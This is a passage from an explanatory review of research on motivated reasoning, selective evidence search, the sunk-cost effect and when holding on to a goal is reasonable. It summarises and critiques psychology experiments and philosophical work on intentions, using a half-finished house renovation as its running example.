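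Requiring stronger evidence to give up than to go ahead does a different kind of harm from one-sided reading. Suppose the owner can get as many reports as they like, in random order. Each report has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the house is worth finishing and a one-third chance if it isn't, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one 1/2, as before. The owner starts from even odds, goes ahead once the odds reach 4 to 1 in favour, and gives up only once they reach 16 to 1 against.

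If the house is not worth finishing, this owner will still go ahead about 24% of the time. An owner who required odds of 16 to 1 either way would make that mistake only 6% of the time. The hasty owner's belief is still accurate, because the odds really are 4 to 1 when they decide to go ahead. They accepted weaker evidence for the answer they wanted, whereas the owner who read five reports out of eight believed something the evidence did not support.

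*Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* points out that the same wish can also prolong a search. Someone who dislikes the best available answer can keep asking for more evidence, especially evidence that would take years to collect. The essay's example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker who consulted for tobacco firms and insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. The essay argues from examples and doesn't test how often this happens.

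People also stop gathering evidence at the wrong time when they don't want any particular answer. Oxera's *Optimal hesitation* describes an experiment by Descamps and colleagues in which 180 students each made 80 guesses about an urn, paying for as many draws from it as they wanted before each guess. A draw cost 10 cents, 50 cents or a dollar, and the researchers calculated how many draws were worth buying at each price. Students tended to buy too many when they should have bought few, and too few when they should have bought many. An owner who goes ahead after a single quote may just be bad at judging how much evidence a big decision needs.

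Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011) report in *The process of selective exposure* that people favour supporting information more at the start of a search than at the end. If so, people who stop early will have the most one-sided evidence. But Jonas and colleagues looked for a change during the search in their first two experiments and found no clear pattern.

### Avoiding news about one's own progress

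Someone pursuing a goal can also avoid finding out how it is going. The homeowner might leave the bank statement unopened, or not add up the invoices. Webb, Chang and Benn (2013) called this "the ostrich problem" and argued that people often avoid or dismiss information about their progress, partly because it may be unpleasant and partly because they may have to change their plans.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found in *The Ostrich Effect* that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts more often when markets were rising than when markets were flat or falling. Investors may have wanted to avoid bad news, but they may also have had less reason to look if they did not intend to trade, and records of account checks can't show what they were thinking.

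*Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* also suggests that people who feel good about having acted may not want to learn that the action achieved little. It offers no data for this either.

Unlike selective reading, avoidance need not leave a person with a false belief. An owner who hasn't added up the invoices may know that they don't know the total, but they can't respond to it. Harkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 experiments and found that prompting people to monitor their progress made them more likely to reach their goals, so the information people avoid is often useful.

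### Wish, belief or coherence?

None of this shows that the goal itself biases the search. People who adopt a goal usually also believe that it is a good one, and that belief could bias the search even if their desire to reach the goal did not.

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) argue in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* that many biases need only a prior belief and a general tendency to process information in ways that fit it. They trace 17 biases to six basic beliefs, such as "I am good" and "I make correct assessments". Their strongest evidence comes from people with no stake in the answer, who still look for and favour information that fits a hypothesis they have been given. Talluri's participants are an example. Oeberst and Imhoff conclude that motivation isn't necessary for the bias, though it can make the bias stronger.

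Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, propose that the mind represents evidence, beliefs and wishes as a connected network and, driven towards coherence, adjusts them together until they fit. Evidence shapes a conclusion, and as the conclusion gains support, it makes the evidence for it look stronger and the evidence against it look weaker. A wish can start this process, but so can a first impression or a mistaken belief. This would explain why people judge information in a way that favours their preferred option before they have made a choice, as in the three studies that found no bias in selection.

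The best evidence that a wish can cause bias comes from experiments that vary only the wish. In the history quiz, everyone saw the same man get a perfect score, and chance decided who expected him as a partner and who expected him as an opponent. The two groups rated him differently, though they had no reason to hold different prior beliefs about him. Kunda's study of caffeine is weaker evidence because it compared existing groups. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. The men presumably had beliefs about caffeine similar to the women's, but they had nothing to fear from the article.

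Chen (2009), in *Cognitive and Motivational Parameters in Motivated Biases in Human Judgment*, varied how important the biasing goal was, for example by making some people more concerned about their health before they judged the taste of different teas. The stronger goal could distort judgements even when the information was clear.

Clear information seems to override a weaker goal. Chen describes an earlier experiment by Kruglanski and colleagues, who encouraged people either to identify with American culture or to distance themselves from it, then had them taste colas and pick the best. When Coke and Pepsi tasted the same and a store brand tasted worse, the first group mostly chose Coke and the second Pepsi. When the store brand was clearly the best, both groups chose it.

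Chen also found that people distorted judgements less when they were mentally tired or had less working memory, which suggests that reaching a desired conclusion takes effort. The tiredness finding is less certain, because Hagger and colleagues (2016) found almost no effect when 23 laboratories tested whether one demanding task weakens performance on the next.

Confidence may help to tell the explanations apart. If belief causes the bias, people who are surer of their view should be more biased. If people are defending themselves against doubt, those who are surer should be less biased, because they have less doubt to defend against. In two sets of experiments on simple perceptual judgements, more confident people were more biased. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people looked longer at the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident.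 In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, confidence increased the weight that people gave to evidence that agreed with them. But Hart and colleagues found the opposite for attitudes and decisions, where confident people showed less preference for supporting information.

Both explanations may be right in different settings. In a dot task, being wrong matters little to people, so belief may be the main cause. When the question concerns a commitment they have made, as it does for the homeowner, doubt is more uncomfortable and a wish to defend the decision may matter more. This interpretation comes from comparing very different studies, and nobody has shown it in a single experiment.

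Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list three things researchers still do not know. The first is when motivated reasoning occurs, and in particular whether the topic has to matter to a person's identity. The second is how it works, since people might apply different arguments to unwelcome evidence or just examine it more closely. The third is how to tell whether a wish caused a given bias.

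Patterns of search are hard to interpret, because someone who reads opposing articles may be open-minded or may be looking for flaws. How people evaluate a fixed piece of evidence is easier to interpret. Celniker and Ditto (2024) ran an experiment of this kind that measured wishes and beliefs separately. Participants said whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked, then judged the methods of a fictitious study with or without knowing its results. Both wishes and beliefs contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that even this design doesn't fully separate the two, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

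The explanations make different predictions when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict. An owner might still badly want the house but have come to think it a waste of money. This owner would look for evidence that the project is hopeless if belief directs the search, but would keep looking for a builder who says otherwise if the wish directs it.

### When the goal is to be right

People can also have accuracy as a goal, and it can make them look harder at evidence they might otherwise miss. Kunda reviews experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, and in one study they predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately. The expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence.

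Hart and colleagues found that people preferred opposing information to supporting information when it would help them achieve their current goal. For example, someone preparing for a debate needs to know the other side's arguments. An engaged goal therefore doesn't always make people search one-sidedly. Whether an owner has a reason to avoid the surveyor or to ring them first can depend on whether the goal is to get the house finished or to have a floor that won't collapse.

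But wanting to be accurate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kunda describes a study in which people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details, apparently because they thought about everything more thoroughly. Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal could strengthen a directional one, since someone with a lot to lose by being wrong may work harder to justify what they want to believe. Nobody had tested this properly by 1990. Hutmacher and colleagues report that incentives for accuracy reduced motivated reasoning somewhat in later studies, but that findings are mixed on whether better reasoners are less prone to it or just better at defending what they already think.

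## Sunk costs: past investment or an unfinished goal?

An owner can get an accurate quote for the remaining work, take the surveyor's letter seriously, and still carry on because they don't want to waste the 60,000 euros already spent. That money is a sunk cost, an investment of money, time or effort that a person cannot recover whatever they do next. The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of such a cost.

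If only future costs and benefits count, continuing a project because of past spending is a mistake, although some philosophers defend exceptions. But the project's owner also has a half-completed goal and may simply want to finish it. That wish usually leads to the same choice as a wish to justify past spending, so telling the two apart takes a careful experiment.

### The rule applied to an aeroplane

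The best-known evidence for the sunk cost effect comes from Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline that has put 10 million dollars into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a plane that radar also cannot detect, and that is faster and more economical. Forty-one of the students said the airline should still spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing its own plane.

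Whether they were wrong depends on how much the finished plane would earn, which the scenario doesn't specify. Suppose the airline has spent 9 million of the 10 million and needs 1 million more to finish the plane.

| Expected return from the finished plane | Overall result of finishing | Overall result of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | −9.2 million | −9 million | Stop |
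| 1.5 million | −8.5 million | −9 million | Finish |

With a return of 1.5 million, the project as a whole loses 8.5 million, and nobody who foresaw that would have started it. Finishing is still right, because spending the last 1 million brings in 1.5 million. The work already done is a reason to continue, since it has cut the cost of getting a plane from 10 million to 1 million, but the 9 million spent on it is not. An owner who says "we've come too far to stop" could be referring to the money or to the work.

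Arkes and Blumer compared these students with 60 others, who imagined that an employee had suggested using the last million of the research funds to develop such a plane from scratch. Only 10 agreed. A plane that cost 1 million might have sounded shoddy, so the researchers asked 60 more students the same question with a budget of 10 million. Again, 10 agreed.

Neither comparison quite matches the original question, in which one more million buys a 10-million-dollar plane. If the expensive plane would earn 1.5 million and the cheap one 0.5 million, someone who ignored sunk costs would finish the half-built plane and reject both of the other proposals, which is how most students answered. Many of them probably made a mistake, since it is hard to see who would buy the worse plane. But the experiment can't show how many, because the group that had spent money had also made progress.

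Other students read the scenarios and estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41 out of 100 when money had already been spent and 34 when it had not. This resembles the optimism of people who have been planning, but Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. The seven-point gap also seems too small to explain why 85% chose to spend the money in the first case and only 17% in the second.

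### Choices with nothing left to finish

Garland and Conlon (1998) and Moon (2001) distinguish two kinds of sunk-cost choice. In a progress decision, a person chooses between investing more to finish something, such as a plane or a renovation, and abandoning it. In a utilization decision, they choose between options that are already finished or available, one of which cost more to obtain. Nothing remains to be done in a utilization decision, so progress cannot explain a preference for the costlier option.

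Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. In the scenario, both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be sold or returned. If only future costs and benefits counted, every student should have chosen Wisconsin, but 33 chose Michigan. Some of the 33 may have answered carelessly or doubted that Wisconsin was the better trip, and a comparison group with equally priced tickets would have shown how many.

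Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at a university theatre 15, 13 or 8 dollars, then excluded six who were buying as couples. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half, the groups did not reliably differ.

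Prices were assigned at random, so the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. But the result is fragile. Price had no reliable effect over the whole season, and the difference in the first half is significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. A 7-dollar discount also had no more effect than a 2-dollar discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have paid.

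Arkes and Blumer use an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler to show why money already spent might affect a choice. A man has won a ticket to a football game, and a friend has paid 12 dollars to go with him. When a blizzard begins, the man with the free ticket decides to stay at home, but the friend wants to go so as not to waste the money.

Thaler explained this with prospect theory, an account by Kahneman and Tversky of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before. For illustration, let a loss of *x* dollars feel like −√*x*. Suppose the blizzard is as unpleasant as losing 9 dollars, which feels like −3, and the game is worth +3. Someone with a free ticket is then indifferent, because 3 − √9 = 0. Someone who paid 16 dollars compares:

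- going: 3 − √(9 + 16) = −2
- staying at home: −√16 = −4

The buyer goes because the blizzard adds to a loss they already feel, so it hurts less than it would by itself. Similarly, an owner who has already spent 60,000 euros may feel that another 10,000 hardly matters.

Prospect theory also implies that people find a certain loss especially painful. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it. Arkes and Blumer add that people dislike admitting they have wasted money, and continuing lets them act as if the spending had been sensible.

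### Separating spending from progress

On a project with a fixed budget, every euro spent reduces what is left to pay and brings the end closer. *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* (Ting, 2009) reviews attempts to separate past spending from closeness to completion. Conlon and Garland (1993), among others, argued that people take heavy spending as a sign that a project is nearly finished and continue because the end is near. This greater willingness to continue as the end approaches is called the completion effect.

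Boehne and Paese (2000) had participants read about a company's project, varying separately whether it was 10% or 90% complete and whether the company had spent a little or a lot on it. Participants were willing to invest further when the project was 90% complete but not when it was 10% complete. The amount already spent made no difference.

Favouring a nearly finished goal is often sensible, as in the fishing task, so an experiment can show a bias only if it varies progress while keeping future costs and chances the same. Ting did this with a bingo cage containing one winning ball. The 186 students each played 30 rounds. In each round they could make up to ten paid draws, without putting balls back, and could stop whenever they liked. Half started with ten balls, while the others started with fifteen but drew the first five for free.

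After the free draws, both groups faced ten balls, with the same prices and the same chance of winning. The price rose with each draw, and from the eighth paid draw on, a draw cost more than it was worth on average. In the rounds they did not win, students with free draws made 5.32 paid draws on average and the others made 4.75. Those with free draws were also more likely to continue past the seventh paid draw. They persisted longer although their progress had cost them nothing and had not improved their prospects.

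Ting acknowledges another possible reason for this. Students with free draws won some rounds without paying, so they had more points and may have cared less about losing a few. The points were also worth no money. Both averages are below seven, so students typically gave up too early, and the extra persistence would have been an improvement for many of them.

Ting also varied the price of the draws, so that the first paid draw was worth 3.4 times its price in one condition and 1.3 times in the other. Students who paid the higher prices stopped sooner, after 4.80 draws rather than 5.30, which is the opposite of what the sunk-cost effect predicts. McCain (1986) and Zikmund-Fisher (2004) had also found that people who had spent more were quicker to quit. In Ting's experiment, though, the next draw cost more too, which was a good reason to stop.

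Heath (1995) offers a more general explanation for quitting early, which is that people set a mental budget for each goal and stop when their spending approaches what the goal is worth. Participants quit sooner when they could keep track of their total spending. They were more likely to continue after heavy spending only when they did not know the return from finishing, because they assumed that a bigger investment would bring a bigger return. The aeroplane scenario also leaves out the return from finishing.

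Ting's own explanation is that a goal becomes more valuable as it gets closer. In a second experiment, 151 students solved word puzzles to win a mug. Ting varied the number of easy puzzles and the number required, so that halfway through, some students were closer to the mug than others. Everyone then drew a rectangle to represent the mug. Students who were closer drew larger rectangles (14.4 square inches on average, against 11.3 for those furthest away) and then spent more time looking for the remaining words.

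Drawing size is a rather indirect measure of value. Carrying on also made more sense for the students who were closer to the goal, who needed about ten more words, than for the others, who needed about twenty. The experiment therefore shows that people work harder when they are close to a goal, but not that they work harder than they should.

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the spending the same and vary who decided on it. In Staw (1976), participants played a company's vice president. Some chose which of two divisions would get 10 million dollars, and others learned that their predecessor had chosen. The division then did badly for five years. Participants who had made the choice themselves gave the division more new money than those who had inherited it.

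Staw's result fits the idea that adopting a goal matters in itself, as it seemed to when people stuck with a choice before investing anything in it. But people usually choose a division because they think it is the better one, and Ting cites later research that found this preference among those who had made the choice. They may have given it more money because they thought it was a good investment.

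### Sunk mental effort

If people treat effort as a cost, past effort should have the same effect as past money. Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) reported this effect in a study that asked people to imagine coming across a slightly better product after choosing one. Those who had worked harder on the first choice were more likely to stay with it. Otto (2010) tried several times to replicate this result and failed.

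In *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues point out that these were utilization decisions. They expected a stronger effect in progress decisions, where stopping means getting nothing for the work already done. They tested this with 36 people in a Montreal laboratory and then with 89 online.

Participants saw a series of "projects", each with a difficulty level and a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. To invest in a project, they had to solve a sum such as 5 + 7 − 4 + 3, shown for three seconds. Some projects ended there. Others needed a second sum, and participants saw a new difficulty level and a new chance of success before choosing whether to continue or abandon the project. Participants knew that a project's success did not depend on getting the sums right. They expected a dollar for each success among five projects picked at random.

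The researchers compared decisions about whether to do a second sum with decisions about whether to start a one-sum project, so one sum remained in both cases. Having already done a sum multiplied the odds of doing the remaining one by about 4.5 in the first experiment and about 8 in the second. By their model, a typical participant in the first experiment would start about 75% of middling projects but continue about 93% of them. In the second experiment, a typical participant would start about 62% and continue about 93%. The effect appeared in 84% of participants in the first experiment and 92% in the second.

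Those are large effects, but other differences between the decisions could explain part of them. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that people making the second decision had already spent more time on the project as well as more effort. Participants also had a forward-looking reason to be more cautious at the first decision, because they did not know whether the project would take one sum or two, and two-thirds of projects took two. By the second decision, they knew that only one was left.

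Participants also faced the second decision only on projects they had chosen to start, and the analysis excluded projects where they got the first sum wrong. The remaining data therefore over-represent projects and moments in which participants were willing and attentive. Finally, someone who has done one of two sums is halfway through the project, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sunk effort from the effect of progress.

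A second comparison avoids most of these problems. The first sum could be easier or harder, so some people had put in more effort than others to reach the same point. If sunk effort matters, those who had put in more should have been more willing to continue, but overall they were not. Whether a harder first sum made a difference depended on how hard the next one was. In the second experiment, for example, it roughly doubled the odds that people would continue when the next sum was also hard.

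Bogdanov and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of past effort matters when the next step is demanding. They suggest that it made no difference when the second sum was easy because people wanted to do easy sums anyway. But in their model, a hard first sum lowered the odds of continuing to an easy one by about as much as it raised the odds of continuing to a hard one. People may therefore have been more willing to do a second sum of the same difficulty as the first, perhaps because they had just practised, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation for the hard sums. The easy and hard sums also differed very little, with people taking 70 milliseconds longer over the hard ones in the first experiment and 2 milliseconds longer in the second.

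The experiments give good evidence that people prefer to finish what they have started, but weaker evidence that the effort they have already put in is the reason. Nobody has yet compared sunk effort in progress decisions and utilization decisions within a single experiment, so it is also uncertain whether that distinction explains the earlier failures to replicate.

### When a goal stops looking attainable

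Past investment could do harm beyond a general reluctance to stop if it makes people less responsive to bad news, such as the rot in the joists. *Struggling to Let Go* (Hubley, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports five studies of whether it does, with 1,217 participants in total.

In the first two studies, students described a personal goal they were thinking of continuing or dropping. They rated how much they had invested in it, how attainable it was and how far they intended to disengage from it. Those who had invested more intended to disengage less, with correlations of −0.43 among 83 students and −0.52 among 201. In the larger study, students also intended to disengage more from goals that seemed less attainable, but this link was much weaker among those who had invested a lot (a slope of −0.23, against −0.62 for those who had invested little). This difference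 did not appear in the smaller study.

Money was less strongly linked to disengagement than other investments were. In the larger study, the correlation was −0.24 for money and −0.52 for both effort and attention. Students' goals are mostly academic, though, so someone paying for a renovation might answer differently.

The remaining studies tried to establish cause and effect. In the third, 525 people online unscrambled words, then worked on a second set that was either hard or impossible. Hubley told half of them that the two sets were parts of one task, to make them feel they had already invested in it, but this half did not report feeling significantly more invested. People who weren't told this spent less time on impossible puzzles than on hard ones, while those who were told spent about the same time on both. Hubley interprets this as reduced responsiveness, but the difference between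 the two patterns could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20).

The fourth study, with 301 people, was again about personal goals. Participants marked how many hours they had spent on a goal that year, on a scale that ended at either 10 hours or 100. Seven hours looks like a lot on the first scale and very little on the second. They also wrote about what might help them reach the goal or what might get in the way. Thinking about obstacles lowered people's commitment to the goal if their investment looked small, but not if it looked large. The results for disengagement followed the same pattern but were not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

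In the last study, 107 students rated a goal twice, a month apart. Those who had invested more at the start were more committed a month later, but their intention to disengage was no weaker. Changes over the month in how attainable the goal seemed had less effect on commitment and disengagement among students whose investment had grown.

These results don't necessarily show bias. Under the rule, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success *p* is above *C*/*V*, the remaining cost divided by the value of success. If success would add 100,000 euros to a house's value, an owner with 70,000 left to pay should go on only if the chance is above 70%, and an owner with 20,000 left only if it is above 20%. If rot lowers the chance from 80% to 60%, the first owner should stop and the second should continue. People who have invested more have often made more progress and have less left to pay,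 so they should respond less to bad news.

Hubley did not measure how much remained to be done. The scales in the fourth study may have affected people's sense of progress, since a nearly full bar can suggest that the end is close. Most students gave low ratings for disengagement, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings of those who had invested a lot may have been so near the bottom of the scale that attainability could hardly change them.

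### Does planning strengthen the sunk-cost effect?

Most sunk-cost studies do not control the person's state of mind. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *He Loves the One He Has Invested In* (*Journal of Consumer Research*), come closest to testing whether an engaged goal strengthens the sunk-cost effect. They propose that thoughts of finding a partner put men into an implemental mindset, as planning does, and that this makes them honour sunk costs even in unrelated choices. They expected no such effect in women, whom they describe as using different mating tactics. They ran a field study and seven experiments, six of them preregistered.

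*Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women when mating motives are activated* (Dolan, 2025) reports several experiments. Typically, heterosexual participants rated photographs of people of the opposite sex and imagined a date with the most attractive one, while a control group rated apartments and imagined talking to the owner. Both groups then responded to standard sunk-cost scenarios. Among 231 Americans, the romantic task made men more likely to finish building a plane after a rival had made a better one, and to use a $100 concert ticket instead of a $50 ticket to a concert they preferred. The task did not affect women's choices.

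Two further experiments tested whether men were just sticking with whatever they had. In one, 561 people had a restaurant reservation that was either free or secured with a deposit. The romantic task made men more likely to keep a reservation if they had paid a deposit, but not if it was free. This is good evidence that the task affected how men responded to sunk costs in a choice that involved no unfinished work.

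The evidence for the link to the implemental mindset comes from three other experiments. In one, 539 people imagined the date or did the control task, then rated how focused they were on planning and acting. Men scored higher after the romantic task than after the control task. This suggests that the effect works through the mindset (mediation), but doesn't prove it, because the romantic task may have changed several things in men at once, and any of them could have affected both the ratings and the choices. Chen and colleagues report ruling out several alternatives, including mood and overconfidence.

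The second experiment tested the mindset directly, without any romantic element. Some of the 551 participants listed steps for dealing with a hypothetical problem, while others only described the problem. Both men and women were more likely to continue with the aeroplane project if they had listed steps. As in most mindset experiments, the planning task was unrelated to the later choice.

The third study combined the two approaches. Some of the 572 participants chose between two laptops, which was meant to put them in the implemental mindset. Among those who did not make this choice, romantic cues made men more likely to keep watching a boring film after an hour. Making the choice left everyone more likely to keep watching, and the cues had no further effect. This would happen if the cues work through the mindset, but also if people were already so inclined to stay that the cues could not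 add much.

Planning therefore seems to make people more willing to continue, but the evidence has two gaps. Neither experiment included people who were still deliberating, so the difference from that group might be smaller or larger. Both also used choices about something unfinished, a plane and a film, so the planners might have been more eager to complete the project without giving any extra weight to what they had spent. The restaurant choice was cleaner, but it was used to test romantic cues, not planning.

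The field study is less informative about sunk costs. Students at a Chinese university bought two-week discount cards for a coffee shop, some with a romantic design and some plain. Men with the romantic design used their cards more often. But everyone had paid the same price, and there was no free card for comparison, so the men may have responded to the design for reasons unrelated to the cost.

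### How well the findings replicate

Two recent projects repeated older sunk-cost experiments as registered reports. In this format, reviewers approve the methods before the researchers collect data, so a journal cannot reject a study because its results are disappointing.

Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated experiments by Soman (2001), who had found that people let money they have already spent influence their decisions but mostly ignore time they have already spent. They recruited 821 Americans online. They measured the effects with φ, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly.

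| Soman's experiment | Original φ | Replication φ |
|---|---|---|
| First: difference between money and time | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Second: effect of sunk money | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Second: effect of sunk time | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The replication found a smaller effect of money. The claim that sunk time hardly matters held in the first experiment but not in the second. Petrov and colleagues also could not confirm Soman's explanation that people would honour sunk time more if something helped them account for it as they do for money. This weakens one of Ting's arguments, which relied on Soman to show that only money produces the effect.

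*Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker for time* (Chambers, 2023), a published review of the replication, includes an objection from the psychologist Christopher Olivola. He argued that people who answer many online surveys have probably seen sunk-cost scenarios before, and that researchers may have told them the "right" answer afterwards. If so, the replication probably underestimated the effect. Olivola also thought that answering one scenario could influence answers to the next. Soman, who also reviewed the project, accepted the results and suggested that the way people treat time is more changeable than the way they treat other resources.

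The second project concerns why people honour sunk costs. Arkes (1996) had argued that they do so to avoid waste, the explanation Arkes and Blumer favoured. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three of Arkes's experiments with 659 people. The first experiment, about a package of films, replicated at a little over half the original strength (an effect size *h* of 0.26, against 0.43). If half of one group agrees with something, an *h* of 0.26 means that 63% of the other group does, and 0.43 means 71%. The second experiment, about a tax programme, did not replicate. The third, about a project to make tents, produced an effect less than half the original size and barely distinguishable from zero.

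People may therefore honour sunk costs partly to avoid waste, but the evidence for this is weaker than the original experiments suggested. Mice and rats also seem to honour sunk costs when they wait for food, and a concern about looking wasteful is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

### One bias or several?

If the sunk-cost effect is a single tendency, people who show it in one scenario should tend to show it in others. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested this with 395 people in two experiments. The first used seven scenarios from Arkes and Blumer, and the second used twelve from various sources.

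The test measured consistency with omega, which estimates how much of the variation in people's total scores reflects something the items have in common. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Omega was 0.57 for the seven scenarios and below 0.2 for the twelve. Answers to the ski trip and aeroplane project scenarios were almost uncorrelated (−0.02), so people who honoured a sunk cost in one were no more likely to do so in the other.

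The scenarios may be poor measures of a real individual trait, or they may measure different things. A person might use the Michigan ticket because they hate losing money, and finish the plane because they think a good manager sees things through. A third possibility is that the situation matters much more than the person. The paper favours the view that the scenarios measure different things, though its data can't rule out the other two.

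A flaw in the experiments makes their results harder to interpret. In one scenario from the first experiment, an employee proposes a new plane. Arkes and Blumer used this scenario as a comparison because nobody had spent anything on the plane, so agreeing to the proposal cannot be a sunk-cost effect. More generally, one answer to one scenario does not show that past spending influenced a person. Someone might agree to finish a plane because they like ambitious projects, and would also have agreed to start it. To measure the effect in an individual, researchers would need that person's answers to versions with and without the sunk cost.

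Low consistency between scenarios is also compatible with a real average effect. If sunk costs make nearly everyone a little more likely to continue, there will be a clear difference between groups, but the differences between individuals will come mostly from other things. Low consistency does make it risky to generalise from one scenario to another. A result about a ski ticket may not hold for a half-built plane or a house with rotten joists. Real stakes can also change the result. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) used real money and found a reverse sunk-cost effect, in which past spending made people less willing to continue.

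## When holding on to a goal is reasonable

Reconsidering a decision takes time and effort, and an owner who reconsidered the renovation every morning would get little of the work done. Most of the researchers discussed so far judged persistence by the reward on offer in a single task, which leaves out burdens that matter elsewhere, such as this time and effort. Some of the persistence that looks like bias in the laboratory may be sensible once those burdens are counted.

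### What a stable goal is good for

Holton and colleagues argue in their review that sticking to a chosen goal saves thought, protects plans from passing temptation and keeps people motivated when the reward is far off. In their main example, someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner can ignore restaurants and other recipes for the rest of the day and think only about where to buy the ingredients. Nobody can plan every possible dinner in detail, so it makes sense to choose one by a rough rule and save careful planning for carrying it out. Other people also come to rely on the choice, so a housemate who has crossed town for pasta sheets has wasted the trip if the cook changes their mind.

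If people keep a goal to save thought, that would explain why players in the fishing task were worse at locating the catches they were not collecting, and why people who do switch goals prefer one that follows the same rule. But Holton and colleagues acknowledge that people are often flexible about how they pursue a goal while staying rigid about the goal itself. A cook who finds the shop out of pasta sheets may drive to another shop without considering another recipe, although finding another shop takes thought too.

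One argument for holding on to a goal is that it can protect people from temptation. This rests on the finding that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so their preferences can reverse as a smaller, earlier reward gets close. Suppose a reward feels worth its size divided by one plus the delay in hours. A takeaway is worth 6, and a home-made lasagne, ready an hour later, is worth 10. Nine hours ahead, the takeaway feels worth 6/10 = 0.6 and the lasagne 10/11 = 0.91, so the person plans to cook. At the takeaway's door, the takeaway feels worth 6 and the lasagne 10/2 = 5, so the person now prefers the takeaway. Someone so committed to the lasagne that they barely notice the takeaway gets the dinner they wanted for most of the day.

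This would explain why good alternatives became less attractive as the fishing nets filled. Holton and colleagues also cite a study in which bringing a goal such as studying to mind made people slower to recognise a word for a relevant temptation, such as "basketball". But unlike a passing craving, a jump in the supply of crab was a real improvement, so a habit that protects people from takeaways would lose them money in the fishing task.

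Goals can also make an activity rewarding in itself. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it's finished. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed something similar among adults playing sport. People may play football to keep fit or see friends, but during the match they want to win, and wanting to win guides each pass better than thinking about their health would. Chu and Schulz proposed a reward of this kind to explain why people stuck with a costlier goal they hadn't started yet. But a fixed bonus for the current goal can't explain why temptation faded faster than frustration in the fishing task.

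The strongest objection to this whole case is that a researcher can attribute almost any excess persistence to an unmeasured cost. Holton and colleagues do make predictions that could fail. Commitment should be stronger where there are many alternatives or information is hard to get, where people expect temptation, and where a goal's value is abstract, as with climbing a mountain. But they leave open whether people adjust their commitment in this way. They also describe a study in which more apathetic people kept going too long with a sequence of actions, which looks more like a failure to check on a goal than an efficient way of pursuing it.

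### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Philosophers had made a similar case by asking what intentions are for. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sets out a design for artificial agents based on Michael Bratman's philosophical theory of human planning. The design allows for the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change while an agent thinks. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can therefore stop weighing up how to spend the afternoon. It works out how to get there, ignores options that clash with the meeting, and makes other plans on the assumption that it will attend. An intention can guide planning in this way only if it is stable, meaning that it resists reconsideration.

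Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits and need not work out each time whether to reconsider an intention. It is reasonable to leave an intention alone if doing so comes from a habit that serves them well overall. He limits this defence to cases in which the person does not stop to deliberate, in answer to the objection that following a good habit when it gives a bad result looks like rule worship. The defence covers a homeowner who walks past an estate agent's window without a thought, but not one who stops, sees that the house in the window is the better choice, and carries on renovating because that is usually a good policy.

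Temptation makes it harder to see how holding on to a goal can be reasonable, because it can change a person's mind about what is best. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking may come to think, with a cigarette in reach, that one more would be fine. Keeping the resolution then seems to mean acting against their own judgement. In *Rational Resolve*, the philosopher Richard Holton (2004) argues that it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what would be best. The smoker would change their mind if they thought about it, but they don't, so their judgement stays the same. On this view, weakness of will is giving up intentions too readily.

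Richard Holton treats a resolution to stop smoking as two intentions, one to stop and one not to let that intention be deflected. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the second intention doesn't help. Temptation makes it seem that there is a reason to smoke, and a rational person who sees a reason for an end sees an equally strong reason for the only acceptable means to it. For someone who intends not to smoke, the only acceptable means is to reconsider that intention first. The craving therefore gives them an equally strong apparent reason to reconsider, which is what the second intention was meant to prevent.

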